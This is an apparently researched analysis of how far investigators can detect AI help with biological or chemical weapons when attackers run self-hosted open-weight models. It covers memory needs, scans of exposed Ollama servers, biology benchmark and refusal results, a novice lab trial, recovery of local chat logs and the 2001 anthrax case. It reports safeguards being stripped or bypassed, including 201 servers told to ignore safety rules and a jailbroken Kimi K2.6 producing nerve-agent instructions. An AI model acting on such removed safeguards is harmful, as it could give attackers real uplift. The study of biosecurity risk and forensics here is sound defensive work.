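Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter. People who run models on their own machines often compress them to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly less accurate because each number is less precise, but cuts the memory needed to a quarter. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes.

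| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | A machine that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 14 billion | 16 to 28 GB | 4 to 7 GB | A good laptop or a gaming computer |
| About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A high-end desktop with at least 96 GB of memory, or one data-centre processor with 80 GB |
| About 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors |

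These figures are minimums because the computer also needs memory for the conversation the model is processing and for its other tasks.

An enthusiast or a small business can own a machine that holds a 120-billion-parameter model. The trillion-parameter model would need seven 80-gigabyte processors just to hold its weights, and manufacturers usually put eight in a server. Such a server costs far more than most individuals can afford and needs more power than an ordinary household socket can supply. Most people who want to run a model that large will therefore rent, and the rental company will have a record of the payment.

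Government laboratories and large companies are exceptions because they may already own suitable servers, in which case there would be no bill for outsiders to find. Tse and colleagues worry most about well-resourced actors like these.

The other exception is someone willing to wait, because a computer can read the weights from a disk as it needs them, though this is much slower than reading them from memory. A typical answer of 500 words has about 700 word fragments. If the disk supplies 5 gigabytes a second and the model uses all 500 gigabytes of its weights for each fragment, a fragment takes 100 seconds and the answer takes about 19 hours. Many very large models use only a small part of their weights for each fragment. If the model used 3 per cent, the same answer would take about 35 minutes.

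No business could serve customers at that speed, but over weeks or months a slow machine could produce the dozens of answers that Anthropic expects a non-expert weapon-maker to need. So the 120-billion-parameter model suits private machines, and the trillion-parameter model usually needs rented ones. However, investigators who find no rental bill cannot rule out that someone used the larger model.

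### Two projects with local models in Anthropic's September report

In Mali, a consultant used a single Claude subscription to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards, identify people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. This component originally required a warrant, but the operator asked for that requirement to be removed.

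Local models on the agency's own premises do this daily work, so the platform survived Anthropic's ban on the consultant. Anthropic can describe the platform in detail because it has the engineering sessions, but it can't tell from them how many dossiers the agency has since produced, or on whom. The local system may well keep a log of requests, since a state agency often wants to know what its own staff are doing. But the log would belong to the agency, so a judge investigating the agency would have to get it from the agency itself. The consultant had designed the platform to get round the Malian rule that some surveillance records require a court order.

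The Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and produced 12 versions of it. Partway through, Anthropic saw the default scenario change to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several major air bases. The researcher also connected the software to the self-hosted model on the internal network.

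Anthropic does not say which model this was. It may have been an open-weight model, but a military research institute could also have trained its own. The company also does not say what the researcher asked the model to do, presumably because it never received those exchanges. Account data and flagged content linked the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, so more is known about who was responsible than about which models helped.

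Anthropic's investigators found the two cases only because both users also needed Claude. Someone who had relied on local models from the start would not be in the report, so it cannot show how common such projects are. A ban can also come too late, because software that a closed model helped to write can later run with any model good enough for the remaining work, which may be much easier than the programming was.

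### Counting self-hosted models from the outside

Researchers can find some self-hosted models by scanning the internet. The largest published attempt is *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using open-weight models. Over 293 days they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

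The total of 175,108 machines is less informative than it looks because it includes every machine that appeared at any time in nearly ten months. About 36 per cent of them, or some 63,000, appeared exactly once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. Another count by the same mapping company, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found about 10,600 exposed copies of the program, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. Much of the gap between the two counts probably comes from the first one's cumulative method.

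Neither count measures how many people run models privately. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer on which it is installed, so a scan can find it only if the owner has changed that setting, on purpose or by mistake. The study also missed anyone who used a different program. A person who wanted to hide dangerous work would have good reason to keep the default setting, and would need no technical skill to do so.

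Within these limits, the study indicates what people run. Compressed 4-bit formats made up 72 per cent of those the researchers saw, and the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits, such a model's weights take up 4 to 7 gigabytes by the formula above, so most of these machines were probably running models much smaller than the 120-billion-parameter one. People with better hardware may be more careful about exposing it, in which case the study would undercount larger models.

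The researchers also found 201 machines with a standard set of instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS treats this number as a minimum because it could read the instructions on only some of the machines. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, which relays a Reuters report, says that the models' instructions were visible for about a quarter of the models and that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity, a very broad category that included hate speech, fraud and violent content. The published findings do not show that anybody used these machines for work on biological or chemical weapons.

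Finding a machine does not always reveal who is responsible for it. The researchers could not identify the type of network for 16 to 19 per cent of the machines, depending on how they classified them. A large company can switch off a machine in its own data centre, but SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no contract or legal power to act when the computer is in somebody's house, even while criminals are using it.

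An exposed machine can also let a stranger use a model without an account or payment. Any log it keeps is in the home or office of someone who may not know about the use. Police who traced a suspicious connection to that address could easily suspect the wrong person at first, as they could with a stolen API key.

Security companies that watch criminals directly also have trouble seeing what they run locally. Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats* reports that in the first half of 2026 criminals increasingly ran altered models on their own equipment, and calls the result "a major visibility gap for defenders". Flashpoint sells intelligence from criminal forums and chat channels, where it counted more than 22 million posts about illicit uses of AI in those six months. It has good evidence of what criminals advertise and discuss, but its evidence of what they run on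 their own equipment is much more indirect, because somebody whose local model works has less reason to ask for help on a forum.

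## What open-weight models without safeguards can do in biology and chemistry

Flashpoint has to infer which models criminals use from their forum posts. The supply of altered models is easier to measure because people share them openly on Hugging Face. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the site listed about 600 models of the most common altered type in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. CBS News found more than 8,000 in October.

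These figures are counts of listings, and the same altered model can appear several times in different compressed sizes. CBS News also counted every result for a single search phrase. The supply has probably grown more than tenfold in about two years, but the listings don't show how many people use these models, or how many of the models contain enough knowledge of biology or chemistry to be dangerous.

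Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing a model's refusals used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that someone with an ordinary laptop can now do it. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, reached a similar view in 2026 after testing several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, called the process "pretty trivial and low-cost".

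Removing safeguards is less certain to work in the largest models, and it can damage their abilities, so an investigator can't assume that an altered copy of a very large model answered as well as the original. Removing safeguards also adds no knowledge, so an altered model's abilities depend mostly on what the original had learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore tested leaving dual-use biology out of a model's training data.

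### Models that answer without any alteration

Some open-weight models answer dangerous questions without being modified. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has measured this with BioTIER, a set of 542 written requests. Its paper, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, gives results for 52 open-weight and closed models that ten developers released between 2022 and 2026.

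Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse 249 of them no matter who asks, because the information is too dangerous. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio would keep from the general public but allow for scientists with verified identities. The remaining 144 are harmless, although many touch on sensitive subjects. A model open to the public should therefore refuse 398 requests and answer 144.

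The least cautious model refused fewer than 10 per cent of the 398 requests, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless requests, and the lowest score on those was 75 per cent, so the strict models were not refusing everything.

Some scores changed while SecureBio was finishing the study. Over three months, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30 per cent after Google added a check to its programming interface. Refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell. Because some of a closed model's refusals come from the service around it, as with Google's check, BioTIER may overstate how much safer the model itself is. This hardly matters for users, who can reach a closed model only through its service.

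SaferAI, another non-profit, found a sharper contrast between two models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Someone who wanted help with this kind of biology wouldn't need to alter GLM-5.2 first. If police find an altered model on a suspect's disk, it suggests that he wanted a model that wouldn't refuse, though he may have had an innocent reason. They couldn't infer this from an ordinary copy of GLM-5.2, even though it may have answered the same questions.

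Refusal tests don't measure whether a model's answers are any good. BioTIER records whether a model answers, and SecureBio plans to grade the quality of the answers later. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small, so their answers may not have been much help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a related result from SPIKE-Bench, a test in which language models wrote protein sequences. Whether a model refused was a poor guide to how risky its sequences were.

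### Scores on biology tests

OpenAI published one of the earlier attempts to measure an open-weight model's ability in biology. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it studied the worst someone might do with the model after tampering with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the results. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

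OpenAI released the model even though, according to Zhang, it had concluded that doing so could make new biological capabilities available. The study is now mainly useful as a record of what open-weight models could do in mid-2025, because developers have since released much stronger ones.

RAND's tests are more recent. Guerra says the open-weight models her team examined had abilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models", meaning the most advanced models of any kind. She did not name the models or give their scores in her interview, so the gap between them and frontier models could still be fairly wide.

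Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the scores of Beam, the company's open-weight model, and 12 other open-weight models on four sets of biology questions. Reflection did not alter any of the models to remove refusals. It gave each set to each model three times, without internet access or other tools.

| Test | What the questions cover | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
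|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (200 questions) | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology (96 questions) | Advanced research problems, answered in free text | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test (107 questions) | Laboratory methods for work with viruses | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
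| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (100 questions) | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On the pathogen test, all 13 models scored above the human reference, the lowest at 48.3 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, and it also had the top score on the virology test and came within half a point of the top score on the pathogen test.

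The human references are not as low as they look. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, experts answered questions chosen to suit their own fields, and the marking is severe. A question typically offers between four and ten statements, and a model or a person earns the mark only by choosing every true statement and no false ones. If mistakes fall at random, then roughly:

share of questions right = (share of statements judged correctly) ^ (number of statements per question)

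If a question has six statements and all of them must be judged correctly, somebody who judges 77 per cent of statements correctly will get 21 per cent of the questions right, and somebody who judges 90 per cent correctly will get 53 per cent. Those results are close to the experts' and Beam's scores on the virology test. So a model that scores two and a half times as high as the experts may be judging about nine statements in ten correctly, compared with nearly eight in ten for the experts. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the percentages in the table suggest.

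World-Class Biology has a different weakness, which is that its markers may have favoured some of the models being tested. The answers are in free text, so Reflection had three AI models mark them by majority vote, using notes written by experts. The markers were versions of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which were also being tested, and models may favour answers that resemble their own.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can also score well because its training data included similar questions. The pathogen test dates only from July 2026, so earlier models are unlikely to have been trained on its questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in biology tests are no longer very useful for comparing models. Recent gains have come mostly on the difficult tasks,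 which researchers think are most relevant to real risks. An average over a whole test can therefore hide these gains.

Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter its weights need about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than the 96-gigabyte desktop that can hold gpt-oss-120b. All 13 models that Reflection tested, including gpt-oss-120b, scored at least 48.3 per cent on the pathogen test, which puts gpt-oss-120b at most 13 points behind Beam. Somebody who chose the smaller model to avoid renting a server would therefore have lost fairly little performance on this test. Their answers would have been slow, however, because Reflection set every model to reason at length before answering, and that takes a long time on a private machine.

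Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its rules means that Beam makes no material difference to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The scores support this, as GLM-5.2 trailed Beam by only 0.3 points on the pathogen test. But the rating sets no upper limit on how dangerous a model can be. If every new model is slightly better than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small while the models become much more dangerous. Reflection also wanted to release Beam, so it had a reason to prefer a standard that Beam would meet.

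Other developers often publish less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four ways of adapting safety tests to models that anyone can change, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four proposals, and most met none. When police find one of these models on a suspect's computer, they may have to commission their own tests to learn what information the suspect could have got from it.

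### The thinner evidence on chemistry

Chemistry has had less of this testing. BioTIER covers only biology, although SecureBio plans to extend it to chemical weapons. The older WMDP test includes questions about hazardous chemistry, but it too measures knowledge rather than the ability to make anything.

CBS News reports that in September 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi K2.6. The model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, including a nerve agent. This shows that the model would discuss such weapons, but not that the instructions would work. CBS News does not mention any check by a chemist, and a journalist or software engineer could find a useless recipe convincing.

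The specialists who found some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate" were judging a closed model from the summer of 2025. Open-weight models have had more than a year to catch up, so the best of them can probably give similar answers now. Nobody has published a review of their answers that confirms this.

The security group Crimson Flare studied altered models that can run offline and concluded that they could ease some stages of research on explosives, chemical agents and biological agents, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026). The group did not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon alone with such a model, because that person would still need equipment, practical knowledge and specialised skills.

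Poisons are a concern even when no sophisticated weapon is involved, because a person who wants to kill one relative needs much less help than a group that wants to attack a city, and may need only a few correct facts.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones measure general ability. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or eight points on the index, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (June 5, 2026). SecureBio also gives a lag of around four months.

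Zhang cites an older Epoch estimate that put the lag at six months to a year. Open-weight developers may have narrowed the gap since then, but a change in method could also explain the difference. According to the newsletter, the four-month figure rests on a generous definition of catching up. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, and open-weight models score 148 in May and 150 in August. A researcher who counts a two-point difference as a tie will report a lag of four months, and one who requires an equal score will report seven.

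An average over many subjects is also a poor estimate for any one of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, but no comparable estimate seems to exist for biology alone. The closest is SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a mixture of cyber and biology tasks. Reflection's comparison left out closed models, so it can't be used to estimate the lag.

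Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight models lag behind those models in biology by less than a year, some reached the same level of ability during 2026, and people can run them without such safeguards.

This does not establish that those open-weight models help novices. The companies added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out such help, so their decision is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic later reached a more definite judgement. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's test, reports that Anthropic's evidence suggested Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model would give experts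 substantial help with new ones. An open-weight model that matched Opus 4.8 in biology would raise the same concern.

### Why a good answer is not uplift

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says AI could lower motivational as well as technical and operational barriers to biological weapons. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model, and a test score measures only the model.

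Tests leave out the user's part of the work, because a specialist has already noticed the problem, decided which facts matter and written them down clearly. In a laboratory, a beginner whose cells keep dying may not mention how he stored them, because he does not know that storage matters. The model may then give an excellent answer that does not address his actual problem. If it gives a bad answer, he may not notice until he has wasted two weeks, and he may then blame his own technique.

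An expert, like the influenza researcher in Anthropic's September report, would ask better questions and catch more of the mistakes, but needs the answers less. People between novice and expert, such as someone with a biology degree who has never worked with viruses, may gain the most because they can use answers they couldn't work out themselves. This is only a plausible guess, since few published results separate people by expertise.

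Reflection acknowledges much the same limit on its own scores, saying that the virology test does not directly assess success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's experimental performance. Its high scores show that open-weight models know enough biology to matter, but not how far a user could turn that knowledge into practical results.

Question-based tests can miss uplift as well as exaggerate it. Multiple-choice questions don't measure how much a person working for months may benefit from having a plan organised, a paper translated or a setback explained. Encouragement is even harder to test. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research centre, told WXXI News that some altered models respond to talk of building a bomb with "Oh, what a great idea". He worries about the effect on someone with no other company. His worry fits Guerra's point about motivation,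 but he was describing how the models respond, and WXXI News gives no case in which such encouragement led to an attack.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Hong and colleagues measured uplift more directly in a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with access to AI and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

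Random assignment is this design's main strength. If participants had chosen whether to use the AI, the more motivated or better-educated ones might have picked it, and the researchers could not have separated the model's help from those participants' own ability.

The result is imprecise because so few people succeeded. If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal. A standard calculation from these numbers gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI that runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, and an improvement of 7 points would roughly double the success rate.

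A trial of this size was unlikely to detect even a doubling. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Laboratory space, materials and supervision for that many beginners would be expensive. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models it used, since most novices who had them still did not finish, but it can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

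The models in the trial were also from mid-2025, and models have improved since. Someone who runs a good open-weight model today may therefore get better help than the volunteers did, even though it trails the best closed models. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models, open-weight or closed.

This result may be consistent with Anthropic's planning trial, in which Opus 4 more than doubled scores. Participants in that trial wrote plans, while the novices in the laboratory had to handle equipment and living material. A model can write much of a plan for its user, but in a laboratory it can only advise. It is quite possible that AI made people much better at planning and only a little better, or no better, at carrying out experiments.

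About five people in the trial completed the sequence using only the internet, so some novices can manage without a model, a teacher or previous training, even in difficult laboratory work that may seem to require expert help. About 19 in 20 of the people with AI failed. Police therefore could not infer from an unskilled attacker's success or failure whether he had used AI.

### The work that a model's answers leave undone

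Getting information out of a model is, in Guerra's words, "one small step on what would be a long pathway" to a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a usable weapon, and release it. A chemical attacker faces broadly similar steps, including finding somewhere to work and avoiding injury. An altered model could discuss all these steps, but the user would still need money, premises and materials.

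A model's advice also depends on what the user can observe and report. If an experiment fails, the user has to recognise the failure, describe it, try something else and wait for another result. That takes time and supplies even when the advice is right. For someone working alone, illness, a cautious supplier or a suspicious landlord could end the project before it reached a problem the model could solve.

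AI can help indirectly with some of the physical work. Guerra treats help with getting round controls on materials as a separate risk from help with the science. She also describes AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision and can help plan and run laboratory work. These agents could eventually reduce the manual skill a person needs, but they would still need a laboratory, which a downloaded language model on a desktop computer does not provide.

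How much these barriers matter depends on the attacker. According to RAND (2026), cutting off key materials and information may stop a lone person with few resources or little expertise, but a well-funded group or a state would be harder to stop. A state weapons programme already has laboratories, suppliers and trained staff, so a model might save it time without giving it new abilities. A lone novice needs the advice more, but is more likely to use a smaller model and to get stuck on work that no model can do for him.

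## What evidence remains after an attack when no AI provider holds a record

An attacker who never contacts an AI company can still leave evidence on a computer, in purchase records, in conversations with other people and in traces of the weapon. Police used this kind of evidence to solve murders and poisonings long before chatbots existed. It is much better for identifying who carried out an attack than for establishing whether they used AI, which model they used, or whether the model made them more capable of carrying it out.

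| Evidence | Who carried out the attack | Whether he used AI, and which model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized computers and phones | Often, through plans, messages and locations | The best remaining source, if the conversations survive | What he asked and what the model answered, but not what he could have done alone |
| Download and cloud billing records | Seldom | That he could have run a particular model, but not that he did | Nothing |
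| Purchases of equipment and materials | Often | Almost nothing | Sometimes whether he had started before he used a model |
| Laboratory access | Often, if few places hold the agent | Nothing | His training and experience |
| Witnesses | Often | Only if he talked about it or somebody saw him do it | What he could do beforehand |
| Analysis of the agent | Where it may have come from | Nothing | Very little |

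### Seized computers and phones

Programs that run models locally usually save conversations, because users like to go back to them. In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) tested how much an investigator can recover from six such programs on a Windows computer. In each of the five that store conversations, they created 100 chats, deleted 50 through the program's own menus, and searched the disk. They recovered all the chats they had not deleted and, depending on the program, anywhere from none to all 50 of the deleted ones.

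Saved conversations can include the time of each message and the name of the model that answered. Some programs also keep copies of documents the user gave the model, so police may learn what a suspect was reading as well as what he asked.

After deleting a model, Jeong and colleagues could still find a record of its download in four of the five programs that download models. Some of these records include the web address the file came from and its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that identifies it. An altered model has a different hash from the original, so police could tell which version the suspect had. If the same file is still online, they could download it and test what information it gives about the agent used in the attack.

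A seized computer can also lead police to a provider they did not know about. Some programs that run local models can also send prompts to a closed model, using an API key saved on the disk. Investigators can use the key to identify which company to ask. The company may no longer have the text, but the program may have saved its own copy.

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) found that three programs for running AI models on Windows and Linux left different amounts of evidence. Murtuza gave a model in each program the same ten prompts, shut the computer down normally and examined the disk. One program had saved all ten prompts and answers, with their times and the model's name. Another had saved the prompts typed directly into it but none of the answers. From the third, Murtuza recovered anywhere from all of the prompts to none, depending on how Murtuza had used the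 program.

If a conversation was never saved to disk, the only copy may be in the computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the program closes or the power goes off. Police who find a suspect's computer running may need to copy its memory before anyone unplugs it. They can plan for this when they raid a house while an attack is still being prepared, but they are much less likely to get the chance if they identify the suspect a year after the attack.

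The conditions in both studies favoured the investigator. The researchers knew which programs they had installed and what they had typed, and Murtuza's machines were newly set up and contained little else. Murtuza also assumes that investigators have full legal access to the computer, and that its owner is neither a state agent nor an expert in hiding evidence. Jeong and colleagues searched only the disk, though, and say that a memory copy or the system's own backups might have yielded some of the missing chats. The results are good evidence that local use often leaves a record, but they can't be used to estimate how often police will find one, since neither study examined a suspect's computer.

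Police still have to connect even a perfect record to a person. If four people share a computer, the log may show that somebody asked about a toxin at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, but not which of them did. Police would have to work that out from other evidence, such as who was at home.

Conversation logs provide some evidence of uplift, meaning how much the model added to a suspect's abilities. If a suspect asks an elementary question in March and a sophisticated one in June, he has evidently learned something, and the log may contain the answer he learned it from. But he may also have learned it from another source, such as a textbook. If the log shows him correcting the model's mistakes, he probably knew the subject already.

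Neither study covered phones. For now, a phone is probably more useful for its messages, photographs and location history than for traces of a locally run model. Those records can show where the owner was when the agent was released and whom the owner told about it.

### Bills, purchases, laboratories and witnesses

Download logs and rental invoices, where a company still has them, are most useful alongside a seized device. If the download site's log and the device's records show the same file downloaded at the same hour, a defence lawyer will find it harder to argue that someone planted the model later.

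Purchases are better evidence of who carried out an attack, because a weapon-maker has to obtain physical things from somebody. A receipt can link a person to a container, a chemical or a piece of equipment, but many of these have ordinary uses. In 1999 and 2000, a US defence agency secretly built a small production plant from off-the-shelf equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and used it to make a bacterium similar to anthrax. An investigator searching the suppliers' sales records would have had to pick out those orders from many innocent ones. A poisoner who needs only a small quantity of one substance would be even harder to find this way.

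Receipt dates can matter too. If a suspect bought most of the equipment before he installed a model, he can't have gotten the idea from it, though it may have helped him later.

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens keep inventories, record transfers and control who enters. When only a few places have a particular agent, these records can narrow the possible suspects from millions to hundreds. They also show what training a suspect had, which is about the closest an investigator can get to knowing what the suspect could have done without AI. The records don't help if the attacker collected the organism from nature or made a chemical at home.

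Witnesses can explain a suspect's motive, which physical evidence seldom shows. If police have no computer to examine, witnesses may also be the only people who know that the suspect used a local model. But someone who saw a chat window may not know which model it was, or whether it was running on that computer or on a company's servers. Former colleagues can describe how skilled the suspect was, but their opinion may change once they hear the accusation.

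Analysis of the agent used in an attack may indicate where it came from and sometimes how someone made it, but not whether the maker got instructions from an AI model, a manual or a friend. The anthrax investigation tested how much such analysis can establish even about the maker.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the FBI and postal inspectors spent over 600,000 hours on the investigation and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses.

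Investigators learned little from the 2001 anthrax letters themselves. They found no fingerprints or hair on the envelopes, and the only human DNA came from a laboratory technician who had examined one of them. They compared marks left by a photocopier with samples from 1,014 sets of copies and found no match. They traced the postmarks to a mail centre in New Jersey that served 625 street boxes, swabbed 621 of these for spores, and found one heavily contaminated box, in Princeton. They confirmed this in August 2002, almost a year after the letters were mailed.

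That same month, the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland. Eight people had given his name to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted that he knew how to weaponise anthrax, and pharmacy records showed he had refilled a prescription for an antibiotic used to treat anthrax two days before each mailing. In his flat, agents found instructions for producing anthrax and a harmless imitation of the powder.

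Hatfill was innocent, and the evidence against him from witnesses, purchases and a search of his home was all misleading. He was taking the antibiotic at least partly for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people who work in biological defence often write about attacks like this one. Investigators excluded him because he had never had access to the part of the laboratory that held what they believed was the source of the spores. He later won compensation.

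The laboratory evidence took longer to gather. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain. Researchers had isolated this strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and have never recorded it in another natural outbreak, so the sender almost certainly got it from a laboratory. Investigators searched transfer records, inventories from more than 100 laboratories, and scientific papers, and found 18 laboratories that had held the strain, 15 of them in the United States. They then used access records to list the people who could have reached it.

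To narrow the list further, investigators used small genetic differences within the strain. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual because of mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to samples from laboratories that held the strain. According to CIDRAP's *NRC*, a news report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, 8 of 947 samples had all four mutations. Seven had reportedly come from one flask at the Army laboratory, and the eighth was collected elsewhere but had reportedly originated in the same flask.

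The flask belonged to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines. By 2007 investigators had concluded that it was the source, and they then used ordinary police methods to investigate the few people who had had access to it. Entry records showed that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, and he could not convincingly explain why. Tiny printing defects linked the envelopes to a batch sold at post offices in Maryland and Virginia, including one near his home. Agents searched his house on 1 November 2007, more than six years after the first letters.

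Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no jury ever heard the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

### What the scientists could not establish

At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. In its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the council agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. It also found the genetic results consistent with the Justice Department's claim that the spores came from Ivins's flask, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where they came from.

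The eight matches among 947 samples, all apparently tracing back to one flask, were a strong lead but did not rule out other sources. The committee noted that the same mutations could have arisen independently in another laboratory's bacteria, and that the FBI had not rigorously examined that possibility. It also found the instructions for submitting samples too loose to ensure that every laboratory prepared them in the same way, and it could not confirm that the FBI had found every laboratory with the strain.

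The FBI replied that the case had never rested on science alone and, according to CIDRAP, credited "the totality of the investigative process". That description is reasonable, and it means that much of the case against Ivins depended on evidence the committee had not reviewed, such as his e-mails and his hours in the laboratory.

The Justice Department had argued that the powder's purity and concentration meant the sender must have had significant technical skill. The National Research Council committee's most relevant finding on uplift was that there was no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time needed to make it. The work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

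### If the sender had used a local model

Nobody could have run a useful language model at home in 2001, but if the sender of that year's anthrax letters had spent the summer asking one for advice on an offline computer, investigators would still have had the same spores, envelopes, contaminated postbox and laboratory entry records. The strength of the case against Ivins would therefore have been about the same.

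Investigators would have needed Ivins's computer to find out whether he had used AI. He agreed to let them analyse the hard drives of his home computers, and they searched his house in 2007. If he still had the same machine and had never deleted the conversations, they could probably have recovered them and learned which model he had used and when. They could then have compared the times with his late nights in the laboratory. But many people replace a computer within six years for ordinary reasons. Investigators could read e-mails going back ten years because e-mail leaves copies with other people and on servers, whereas a conversation with a local model may exist only on one disk.

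The logs would have been less help in judging uplift, meaning how much a model added to the sender's abilities. If Ivins was the sender, a model would probably not have taught him much about producing spores, because he was already one of the country's leading anthrax researchers. If the sender was less experienced, a model might have mattered a great deal. Scientists could not have determined from the powder whether its maker had help, because they could not tell how skilled he was.

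The possibility of AI help would also have made it harder to choose suspects. The FBI looked for people with access to the strain, knowledge of how to produce anthrax, and experience in microbiology. Access would have been as good a test as before, because a model cannot supply the strain. Knowledge and experience would have been somewhat less reliable tests, because someone with access but little training might have used a model to make up for some of the expertise they lacked.

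An accurate record of AI use can also mislead investigators. Steven Hatfill was wrongly suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. If agents had found a local model on his computer with a long history of questions about anthrax and the post, the press would have treated it as close to a confession, and the investigation would have focused on him even more. Yet he could have typed every question for a training exercise.

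### Early warning and later reconstruction

A conversation saved on a suspect's disk may contain the same words as a provider's log. The main difference is when somebody else can read them. A provider's software can check a request as it arrives, and Anthropic was able to investigate the chikungunya project because a classifier had blocked a grant application. But the police normally have no reason to look at the files on a private computer until they suspect its owner.

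In 2001, investigators did not know at first that there was a crime. The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September. Doctors mistook some early skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints, and officials did not announce a case of anthrax until 4 October. The sender posted the second and last set of letters between 6 and 9 October, before the FBI had recovered any of the first.

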